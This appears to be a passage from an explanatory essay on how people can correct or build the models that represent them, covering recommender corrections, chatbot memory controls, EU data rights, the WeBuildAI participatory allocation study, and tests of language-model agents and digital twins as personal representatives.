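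The share of the effect credited to each layer depends on the order of removal. The searches were removed after the boosts and reserved positions, so 13.7 points measures their effect without those two layers. If the searches had been removed first, the boosts would have had fewer painting videos to lift, and the loss might have been larger. A builder who passes a correction only to the ranking stage will still get a weak result, because ranking can't promote a video that no search has found.

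Instagram's own software decides which videos count as matches, so it could include some that are off topic. A separate AI model checked a sample of the videos and classified 87.2% of the matches as on topic. Versions of that model had agreed with human judges on 93% to 98% of 137 test pairs.

Removals are harder to assess. Instagram already filters out videos that it has grouped under a removed topic. In another randomised experiment, it also demoted videos that resembled the topic. Removed interests then reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often at 28 days. But Guo and colleagues don't report how often they reappeared without the extra demotion, so someone who removes Reality TV can't tell from these figures how often to expect it back.

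Users had mixed reactions to the videos that they had asked for.

| | Matched to an interest the user added | Other recommendations to the same users |
|---|---|---|
| Videos liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive feedback taps for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points more often | |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less | |

People may approve of painting videos more than they feel like watching them at the end of a long day. Or the videos that Instagram finds for a new interest may be shorter, or worse, than those it picks from years of viewing data. This comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't separate the two explanations. A company would conclude that corrections were making the feed worse if it judged the feature by viewing time, but better if it judged by likes.

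Giving edits precedence has a drawback, because edits can become outdated too. A user who added Painting in January and has skipped every painting video since March has probably lost interest, but the entry stays until they delete it. The builder could have the system prompt the user to confirm the entry. This is better than removing it without telling them, which would let the system override the user's edits again.

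### Asking for less

A request to avoid something can even backfire. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested systems that recommend films from a written profile. Their 94 topics included 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies. For each topic they took ten people's profiles, added a sentence asking for more of it or less of it, and had the system rank 100 films, half of them on the topic. They scored each ranking by

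$$AUC = P(\text{an on-topic film ranks above an off-topic one})$$

which is 0.5 if the order is random. A request for more should raise the score and a request for less should lower it.

| How the system ranks films | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rates each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Embeddings compare the profile with each film's description | +0.064 | +0.047 |

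With embeddings, people who asked to see less of something would have seen more of it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a hostile one, makes the profile more similar to films about that topic. The genre tests of CCBR showed a related weakness in a system trained only on profiles of people's likes.

The language model did better, moving 89 of the 94 topics up on request and 76 down, though not far. With 50 films on the topic and 50 off it, a change of −0.027 reverses fewer than 70 of the 2,500 possible pairs. A request for fewer films in which the dog dies changed the score by only 0.0011, or about three pairs, which would have left the list practically the same.

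In such cases, the model often lacked information about which films the request applied to. When Zhou and colleagues added that information to the film descriptions, the average change for content warnings grew about tenfold, from −0.017 to −0.172. So a system can store and read a correction but still lack the facts to act on it. Rewording the profile won't help the user much here, but the builder can label the films.

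Rewriting the whole profile also worked better than adding a sentence at the end, probably because an added sentence leaves older, contradictory lines in place. All the edits were simulated, and the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and probably has information about fewer films than current models do. Zhou and colleagues also left out 53 content warnings because the model often refused or misread the requests.

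### Weighing a request against past behaviour

Even a system that understands a request has to decide how much it counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add it to the usual sum of predicted clicks and likes:

$$\text{score} = \text{score from past behaviour} + w \times v$$

Here $v$ is how well an item fits what the user has typed, and $w$ is a weight that the platform chooses, though it could let the user choose it. Suppose a user types "Never recommend me war movies". In this invented example, a war film scores 0.9 from past behaviour and 0.1 for fit, while a comedy scores 0.5 and 0.9. The comedy ranks above the war film only if $w$ exceeds 0.5. With a lower weight, the user sees the war film first and concludes that the system has ignored them.

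A weight can't fully enforce a request that says "never", because a film with a high enough score from past behaviour can still be recommended. Carroll and colleagues mention filtering by a threshold as an alternative to adding scores. Filtering suits "never" requests, while a weight suits requests like "more comedies, please". The builder has to distinguish the two kinds of request, and should ask the user when the wording is unclear.

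A large language model would be far too slow to compute $v$ for every item, so Carroll and colleagues had one make 220,000 judgements about films and simulated requests, then trained a faster model to imitate those judgements. The faster model processes a new request in a single computation, so the request can affect which films the system retrieves as well as how it orders them. In a simulation, a language model tried to steer one person's recommendations towards another's. Typed requests closed 30% to 45% of the gap that genre and decade filters had left.

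Carroll and colleagues also tried the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters and typed requests. On a seven-point scale, requests raised their sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7. They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that chance could explain. Most participants were film enthusiasts, and some were the researchers' own contacts. They rated the system after only a few minutes, so the study is better evidence that people like typing requests than that the requests keep working a month later.

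### Correcting a chatbot's memory

A chatbot may store the same fact in several places, so correcting it in one place can leave the others unchanged. The companies' controls differ in which of these places they affect.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| What users can see | A memory summary, saved memories, and the sources behind some replies | A memory summary, sorted into categories |
| How they can change it | Type a correction, or highlight text and correct it | Rewrite or delete any line, or describe the change in a prompt |
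| What the summary omits | Details that are less relevant or unsuitable, and some sources | Anything beyond the major details |
| If they switch memory off | Past chats remain | Existing memories remain |
| If they delete a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Gemini stops drawing on that chat |

The ChatGPT column comes from OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, and most of the Gemini column comes from Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. When Engadget's article was published, only paying subscribers in the US could open Gemini's summary. Claude has had a memory summary since September 2025, when Anthropic introduced it for business customers. They could read it in their settings and change it by telling Claude what to remember.

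Suppose someone told ChatGPT in March that money was tight, then found a better job in June and corrected the summary. The March chat still exists, and a saved memory based on it may too. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces how often ChatGPT brings the subject up but deletes nothing. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the information completely to delete the saved memory, the chat in which they first mentioned it, and any file that contains it, and to deal with connected apps such as email. If they only switch memory off, ChatGPT may relearn the information from the old chat when they switch memory back on.

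Unlike Meta with CLEAR, OpenAI doesn't promise on its help page that a user's correction will take priority over what ChatGPT later infers. Users can check by asking a question whose answer depends on the correction, both the same day and a few weeks later. In Gemini, it is also worth rereading the summary after deleting a chat, because lines already based on that chat may remain. Engadget reports that Gemini keeps a dated history of edits, which would help users see whether a deleted line has come back.

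Chatbots still get this wrong fairly often. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results for 2026. ChatGPT scored 82.8% on recalling facts, 71.3% on following preferences, and 75.1% on staying accurate over the long term, up from 52.2% a year earlier. OpenAI was testing its own product, but even its figures suggest that recalling a preference and acting on it are separate problems.

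Removing something from a chatbot's memory doesn't remove it from the company's records. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

### What EU law adds

In the EU, people have some rights over these records regardless of what controls a company offers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferences as well as facts, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. People can therefore ask a company for a copy of what it has inferred about them, as Dash and colleagues' volunteers did with ChatGPT.

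People can also have inaccurate data corrected, and the company must normally pass the correction on to anyone it has given the data to. This works well for a fact such as "lives in Lisbon", but it is less clear how it applies to a prediction such as "would probably enjoy painting", which may be reasonable even if it turns out wrong. For predictions, the right to object may be more useful, or the right to withdraw consent if the company relies on consent. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory, and users can send Google an objection or a correction request through its help centre or from a menu below any response.

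The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. These rules almost certainly don't cover film recommendations. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to the decisions these rules cover, and they can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what that information has to include, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the system had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims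 that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which then weighs its interest in secrecy against her interest in the explanation. Under this judgment, an agent's builder would do better to show users statements such as "we would have booked the other flight if you had valued an hour at $10" than a table of weights.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to state the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those criteria. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Users of these platforms can therefore opt out of profile-based recommendations, but the Act doesn't require platforms to let them edit their profiles.

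In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to let companies refuse some access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data, and to relax the rule on automated decisions. Anyone who plans to rely on these rights should check the proposal's current status.

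## Letting people build the model that represents them

A company that lets users correct a profile has already decided what the profile contains and what it is for. People can also build the model themselves from the start. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, tried this for a decision that affects many people. Shops call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handles over 100 donations. Dispatchers often picked whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations.

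The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving time. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work on this problem with 23 participants from four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant got a model of their own views, and the models then voted on where a donation should go. Fifteen participants completed all the individual sessions. The other eight left after one or two because their schedules or jobs changed.

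### Two models of the same person

The procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers chose the features. They started from earlier interviews about fair allocation and kept factors that people had mentioned often and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the number of clients an organisation serves, the type of donation, how recently and how often the organisation had received food, and the poverty, income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood.
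2. Participants compared pairs. Each saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the donation. A program then fitted a weight for each factor, using a random utility model much like the one for the traveller's fares.
3. Participants wrote explicit rules. They gave points to each factor by hand, tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Afterwards, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain the learned model.
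4. Participants compared the two models. They first judged 50 new pairs, which served as held-out choices. A researcher then showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant.
5. Participants picked the model that represented them better, and only then found out which one it was.

Building both models changed some people's views. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing his rules, he decided that size shouldn't count, and he used the next set of pairs to check whether he could stick to that.

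### Why people chose the model they did

Ten of the fifteen chose the learned model and five chose their written rules. Many of the ten had built the learned model last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others found it subtler, or liked that its scores changed gradually, while the scores from their own rules jumped from one level to the next.

Four of the five participants who kept their written rules thought the rules were better at weighing what mattered and ignoring what didn't. A learned model might, for example, give an organisation more points for every extra client, even though the person it represented had never intended that. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations, which a simple weighted sum can't represent because its score can only rise or fall steadily with size. Lee and colleagues tried more flexible formulas, but these predicted people's choices slightly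 less well, probably because each person had given too few answers to fit the extra weights.

The fifth was the director of a shelter and food pantry. His written rules matched 76% of his held-out choices and the learned model matched 90%, but he chose the rules. He believed that policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust the answers he had given case by case. A builder who picked the model with the higher match rate would have given him the one he rejected.

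One of the charity's employees also got two conflicting models. Her written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her answers to the pairs favoured short drives because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She liked the written model as an ideal but chose the learned one, since travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues suspect that writing rules makes people think abstractly, while comparing pairs makes them picture real organisations. If so, the method partly determines whether the model captures what people approve of on reflection or what they would do on a working day.

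Match rates were available for 14 of the 15 volunteers. On average, the learned models matched 83% of the volunteers' held-out choices and the written rules matched 78%. The test favoured the learned models, because they had trained on questions of the same form and often on more recent answers. For one volunteer, the learned model matched 56% of her choices, compared with 80% for her written rules. Offering both methods makes sense, because each can expose mistakes in the other.

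### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The *Borda rule* turns these rankings into points. If there are $m$ organisations, each model gives $m-1$ points to its first choice, $m-2$ to its second, and so on down to zero for its last. The organisation with the most points in total wins.

Suppose there are two voters and three options. Voter 1 ranks a over b over c, and voter 2 ranks b over c over a.

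| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from voter 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option b wins because one voter ranks it first and neither ranks it last. The result also depends on c, which neither voter ranks first. If c closed for the day, a and b would tie with one point each, even though neither voter had changed their mind about a or b.

WeBuildAI ranks options by Borda count, as a pooled reward model in effect does, but it keeps each person's model separate. The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with each one's score and its average rank in each of the four groups, and makes the final choice.

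Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. Nearly all gave the most weight to the charity's staff, who know the whole operation, and the least to donors, whose involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Lee and colleagues averaged the answers and divided each group's share equally among its members. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Group | Votes out of 100 | Models | Votes per model |
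|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

Each employee therefore has about five times as many votes as someone from a recipient organisation. If voter 1 had five times as many votes as voter 2, option a would win by 10 points to 7.

Lee and colleagues think participants are very unlikely to gain by misreporting their views, because each model affects many decisions that nobody can predict. That seems too confident for recipient organisations. A pantry in a poor neighbourhood benefits if the models put more weight on poverty, and its director doesn't need to predict any particular donation to know that. The researchers do say that someone should test this in practice.

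### Approving your own model but not the result

In the two-voter example, voter 1's model represents her perfectly, but she still doesn't get her first choice. If she objects, correcting her model won't help, because her disagreement is with the voting rule, the weights or the other voter's opinions.

The nearest real case was a volunteer in her twenties. She had put a lot of effort into her model, which gave the most weight to food access, income and poverty. When she saw that the staff's models gave these factors much less weight, she trusted the charity less. She also couldn't tell whether other participants had taken as much care. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to create it, and she was glad that a person would make the final decision.

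She did not reject the collective result, but people in a more divided group might well reject theirs. These participants were volunteers who mostly agreed on the basics, since every group's average model ranked distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method where opinions are polarised.

All the participants said involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer, but they had different reasons for trusting it. One donor trusted it because he had come to know the researchers. That is a sensible reason, but it wouldn't help him judge a system whose builders he had never met. A builder who wants to find out what people endorse should ask them separately about the personal model, the voting rule and a sample of the group's decisions.

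The final algorithm also used the models of the eight people who left early, including four of the six donors. The models predicted these people's answers about 82% of the time. But they left before the session in which the others examined their two models and picked one, so accuracy is the only evidence that the models represent them.

### What the algorithm did with past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity had handled over five months in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

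| | Dispatchers | Participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread donations more evenly and sent more food to poor neighbourhoods, without making volunteers drive further. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same amount and 100 when one gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. Choosing recipients at random would have lowered it to 32, so evenness alone is easy to achieve. Unlike random choice, the models also directed food towards need.

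This was a simulation that allowed for only some of the constraints that dispatchers faced, such as opening hours and the types of food an organisation accepts. A real pantry might have turned down a delivery that the simulation counted as a success. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the result with an algorithm that the staff or the researchers had designed alone. The algorithm probably improves on overworked dispatchers, but the figures don't show that participation was the reason.

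### How much was open to discussion

Many projects that call themselves participatory give people much less to decide. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the people behind them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as the explanation beside a recommendation. Only eight let them influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee said that when they called work "participatory", they often meant it included two hours of participation.

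None of the projects let participants decide not to use AI. This is partly because Delgado and colleagues chose only papers that described the design of an AI system. But their interviewees also said that people could often discuss only how an organisation would use AI, not whether it should.

Sloane and colleagues criticised such practices in 2020. According to Delgado and colleagues, Sloane's group distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warns that participation can be extractive or token. Participation is token when the organisation can say that it consulted people, but nothing they said could have changed the system in any way that mattered.

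WeBuildAI answers much of this criticism. Participants set the weights that determine the ranking and helped decide how much each vote counts. Those who stayed in the study met the researchers at least four times. However, the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm, and the researchers picked the final factors. For example, people in the earlier interviews had mentioned how quickly an organisation can hand out food, but the final list has no direct measure of this, so participants who thought it important could not give it any weight.

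The people who eat the food have the most at stake, but they were also absent. Lee and colleagues give understandable reasons for this. These clients generally don't know how the deliveries work, and the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues say reflects the city's volunteers and non-profit staff. They planned to include clients and recruit more widely in the next version.

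Delgado and colleagues also question the use of trained models as stand-ins for people, citing WeBuildAI as an example. They argue that such projects treat a model trained on someone's preferences as equivalent to those preferences, though the model captures only one moment and can become outdated. One researcher told them that participants' priorities often changed a great deal during the process as they began to consider what others needed. Retraining helped with changes during the study, but a model that votes for years would need its owner to review it regularly.

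### Language models as representatives

WeBuildAI took several hours of each person's time and handled one kind of decision, based on a few factors. A language model could in principle represent people on any subject they can discuss. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging such a representative by whether the group reaches an equivalent outcome when the agent takes the person's place. The agent doesn't have to use the person's words.

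Jarrett and colleagues tested this with records of 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. An AI mediator had drafted a statement for each group, the members had criticised it, and the mediator had revised it. The researchers replaced the members' criticisms with ones from language models. When the models had been trained on other people's criticisms, the revised statements were about as acceptable to the group as the originals. However, another AI model estimated how acceptable they were, and nobody asked the group members.

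A poor representative can also meet this standard if the procedure ignores the person's unusual opinion, because the outcome would be the same either way. By one of the two measures in the study, it made little difference which language model replaced a single person, and the researchers noticed that the mediator tended to disregard outliers. A donor with fewer than two votes in 100 could have the same problem in WeBuildAI.

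Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, went further and opened a public website where agents take part in discussions for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. It can then join discussions without asking, write an opinion for the user, propose a statement for the group and rank other agents' statements. The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time instead of adding up Borda points. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

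The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the language model's own tendencies were replacing what it had learned about the user. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and varied opinions can still misrepresent users.

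Users could edit or withdraw anything their agent had written, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only eight revised one. The others may have agreed with their agents or never looked at the opinions, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they approved. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future opinions. If the agent has already misrepresented its user in ten discussions, the user has to find and fix the opinion in each discussion.

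Low and colleagues also compared ways of producing the group's statement in ten discussions. Two AI judges estimated how often each agent's user would prefer a given statement to a simple summary of everyone's opinions. The site's own method won 62% of these comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other, but its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. Statements from a single language model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that agents did not recognise these more specific statements as their own, but the judges disagreed. The statements won 26% of comparisons according to one judge and 87% according to the other, so a builder would need to ask the users themselves.

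A comparison with real people also gives reason for caution. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares agents with a citizens' panel on whether to resume building nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori in South Korea. At the start, 57% of the panel supported resuming, while support among the agents ranged from 29% to 89%. The agents also responded strangely to arguments. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when a counter-argument was labelled as their own earlier statement. They were less likely to switch when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. Giving each agent its panellist's real first answer brought the final result closer to the panel's, mostly because agents took the side they were given.

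Some researchers have also modelled people who didn't take part. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimate how people who abstained would have voted in 363 elections and participatory budgets (votes on how to spend public money). It reports that fair voting methods are more resilient to AI bias. A fairer voting method can limit the damage from an inaccurate persona, but it can't show that the absent voter would approve of being represented that way.

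Low and colleagues suggest asking users for corrections while they are already on the site. They also suggest splitting an agent's memory into separate entries, so that users can see which opinions each entry influenced. For any decision with real consequences, I would go further and count an agent's ranking only after its user has confirmed it. Unconfirmed opinions could still inform the discussion if they were clearly marked.

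## Testing the model and the person's approval of it

Asking users to confirm what an agent does for them helps only if they can tell whether it represents them. Fell's study of home energy agents suggests that people can feel well represented by an agent that often disagrees with them. He took 12 people in the UK through three stages:

1. Participants filled in a survey about their values, personality, household and home. GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description that addressed them as "you".
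2. In a video interview, participants corrected the description and added to it. They then responded to three energy scenarios and read their agent's responses to the same ones. If the two differed a lot, software rewrote the description using what the participant had said, and the agent tried again.
3. In a follow-up survey, participants responded to new scenarios and rated their agents. Fell had the agents respond to these scenarios separately, and participants did not see the results.

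Ten participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. On the new scenarios, some agents sided with their participant every time, while others almost never did.

The disagreements followed a pattern. Participants sometimes chose "neither support nor oppose", but agents never did, and agents more often felt "strongly" where people felt "somewhat". When a scenario asked for a number, participants' answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the participant against. The participants worried about needing the car urgently, whereas the agents wrote about benefits to the electricity grid.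 The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so each agent had only general information about its participant.

Correcting an agent didn't always help with later questions. In the interviews, agents kept supporting a social tariff (cheaper energy for people who struggle with bills) until their descriptions specifically ruled it out. After one participant made this correction, the follow-up survey included a proposal involving social tariffs, which their agent opposed but the participant was neutral about.

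### Why people may trust an agent too much

Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine" because helping to build the agent gave people reasons to trust it that had little to do with its accuracy. For example, participants saw only three tests, and an agent that did badly could try again.

The descriptions were also flattering and often vague. When participants asked for corrections, they often wanted a statement toned down. One objected to the phrase "environmentally responsible", saying that whether he really was is "another matter". People tend to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum or Forer effect. Bertram Forer demonstrated it in a 1949 paper. He gave every student in a class the same personality description, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5.

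Participants may also have approved of their agents out of pride. People value things more when they have helped to make them, which researchers call the IKEA effect. Participants may have preferred an agent that made them sound considerate, too. One participant supported a tariff that varied by time of day because it might stop people watching television all day. The agent pointed out that struggling households may find it hard to change when they use power. This was quite different from the participant's own reason, but the participant said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

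These explanations are plausible, but Fell did not test them separately or compare his participants with people who had not helped build their agents. He warns that 12 people are too few to estimate how common overtrust is. The follow-up survey answers also aren't a stable truth to check the agents against, because people rarely have settled views on energy tariffs and might have answered differently another day.

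Changeable answers can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. If participants had only been wavering, their disagreements with the agents about car charging should have gone in both directions. No participant could have noticed that the disagreements leaned one way, because each saw only their own agent.

The agents did best on scenarios where most participants gave the same answer. An agent with no information about a person would probably do well on those too, so a builder needs to know how much of an agent's accuracy comes from its model of the user.

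### Measuring accuracy against a baseline and a ceiling

A builder can find out with four measurements:

1. Collect choices from the user that the agent has not seen, and that resemble the decisions it will make. The user shouldn't know that these choices will score the agent. Otherwise, as Ellis and Huang point out, they may choose what makes the agent look accurate instead of what they prefer.
2. Have the agent predict the choices with no information about the user. Its match rate is the *baseline*.
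3. Have it predict them again using the user's profile.
4. Ask the user the same questions about two weeks later. The share of answers they repeat is an estimate of the *ceiling*, since no model can predict answers that vary at random.

The share of the achievable gain that the profile captures is

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{\text{match rate} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

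In the lottery experiment, the match rate was 65% at baseline, 71% with people's own prompts, and 74% with their past choices. If we assume a ceiling of 85%, an agent could gain at most 20 points over the baseline. The gain was 6 points with the prompts (30% of the possible gain) and 9 with the past choices (45%).

Some researchers simply divide the match rate by the ceiling. This would make the agent with past choices look close to perfect, with a score of $74/85$, or 87%, even though the agent with no information would score 76%.

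A good model can predict people's answers more often than they repeat them, so the repeat rate can understate the highest possible match rate. If someone picks option A nine times out of ten, the probability that they give the same answer twice is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, but a model that always predicts A will be right 90% of the time. When people repeat 85% of their answers to two-way questions, the highest possible match rate is between 85% and 92%. It is 85% if they choose at random on some questions and always give the same answer on the rest, and 92% if they are equally likely to depart from their usual answer on every question.

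| Ceiling | Share captured by the prompt | Share captured by past choices |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 85% | 30% | 45% |
| 92% | 22% | 33% |

Past choices capture one and a half times as much as the prompt whatever the ceiling is, so a builder can compare two agents without knowing the ceiling exactly. The builder does need to know the ceiling to decide whether further work on the model is worthwhile.

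These figures are all averages over many people. With 13 held-out choices from one user, a match rate of 74% has a standard error of about 12 points, which is larger than the gain from the profile. Even with 100 choices, the standard error would be more than 4 points. For a single user, the test can reveal a badly wrong profile, but it can't distinguish a good one from a slightly better one.

### How often people change their own answers

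*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an early study to use such a ceiling. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. They also took a personality test and played economic games for real money. The researchers had a language model answer as each person would. They first used GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the match rates below. The last column is calculated from those rates, with the most common answer as the baseline.

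| Basis for the prediction | Match rate on the survey | Share of the achievable gain |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

People therefore changed about one answer in five within two weeks, although few of these attitudes should have shifted in that time. Their personality scores were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two occasions. In the games, where they decided, for example, how much money to share, their choices moved by an average of 21% of the scale. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, reports an average consistency of 81.7% across 17 tasks. That figure includes partial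 credit for close numerical answers, so it doesn't mean that people changed 18% of their answers. A builder can't be very confident in a ceiling taken from another study and should measure it on the kind of decisions the agent will make.

Park and colleagues also checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. Without this check, an agent can score well by looking up an answer that the person has already given in the interview.

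The interviews could have been shorter, since removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered the match rate only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But neither interviews nor surveys helped to predict choices in the games. Predictions from both together were off by an average of 29% of the scale, compared with 27% from demographics alone and 28% from assuming that everyone made the average choice. This is a concern for anyone who plans to build a spending agent from an interview, because a person's account of themselves may predict their opinions far better than it predicts what they do with money.

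Three of the researchers founded a company, Simile, that develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Digital twins on new questions

A *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about a real person so that it can answer questions as that person would. The original version of Park and colleagues' study reported that its agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again, and an early test with *Twin-2K-500* reported 88%. Both figures divide the model's accuracy by people's own consistency, so neither shows what a model without personal information would have scored.

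Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from *Twin-2K-500* to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and had the twins answer the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 83%. The percentages aren't match rates, and even random answers score well on this measure.

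| What GPT-4.1 had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, without the model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Giving the twins hundreds of each person's answers made them 1.4 points more accurate than giving them no information at all. The gain over giving them only demographics could have been due to chance. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins rank people from low to high. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might give both a 3, while twins based on all their answers might give 3 and 5. The second pair is in the right order, but every answer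 is still one point off. A company could use that order to find the customers most likely to buy, but it is much less useful to an agent acting for one person.

Peng and colleagues also compared each twin with the model it was built on, without any personal information. The twins' answers were closer to that model's than to those of the people they represented, with average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 measures. Fell saw the same uniformity in his energy agents.

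Some of the twins' errors were systematic. The twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than people did and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A personal agent with the same bias might hand over its user's data too easily. Twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, and they were too rational. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that twins behaved more like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks than like people. According to the paper, twins are easier to defend when used to reproduce a person's profile of answers, especially if the prompt contains plenty of relevant information.

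The relevance of the personal data to the questions may explain much of the difference between the two large studies. Park and colleagues mostly used interviews and surveys about society to predict answers about society, while Peng and colleagues tested predictions on new topics. A better model may also help. When Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64% of the time. But Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none made their twins more than modestly accurate. Evidence that an agent can predict its user's political views is therefore a poor reason to let it make unrelated choices for them, such as where to go on holiday.

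### Catching contradictions

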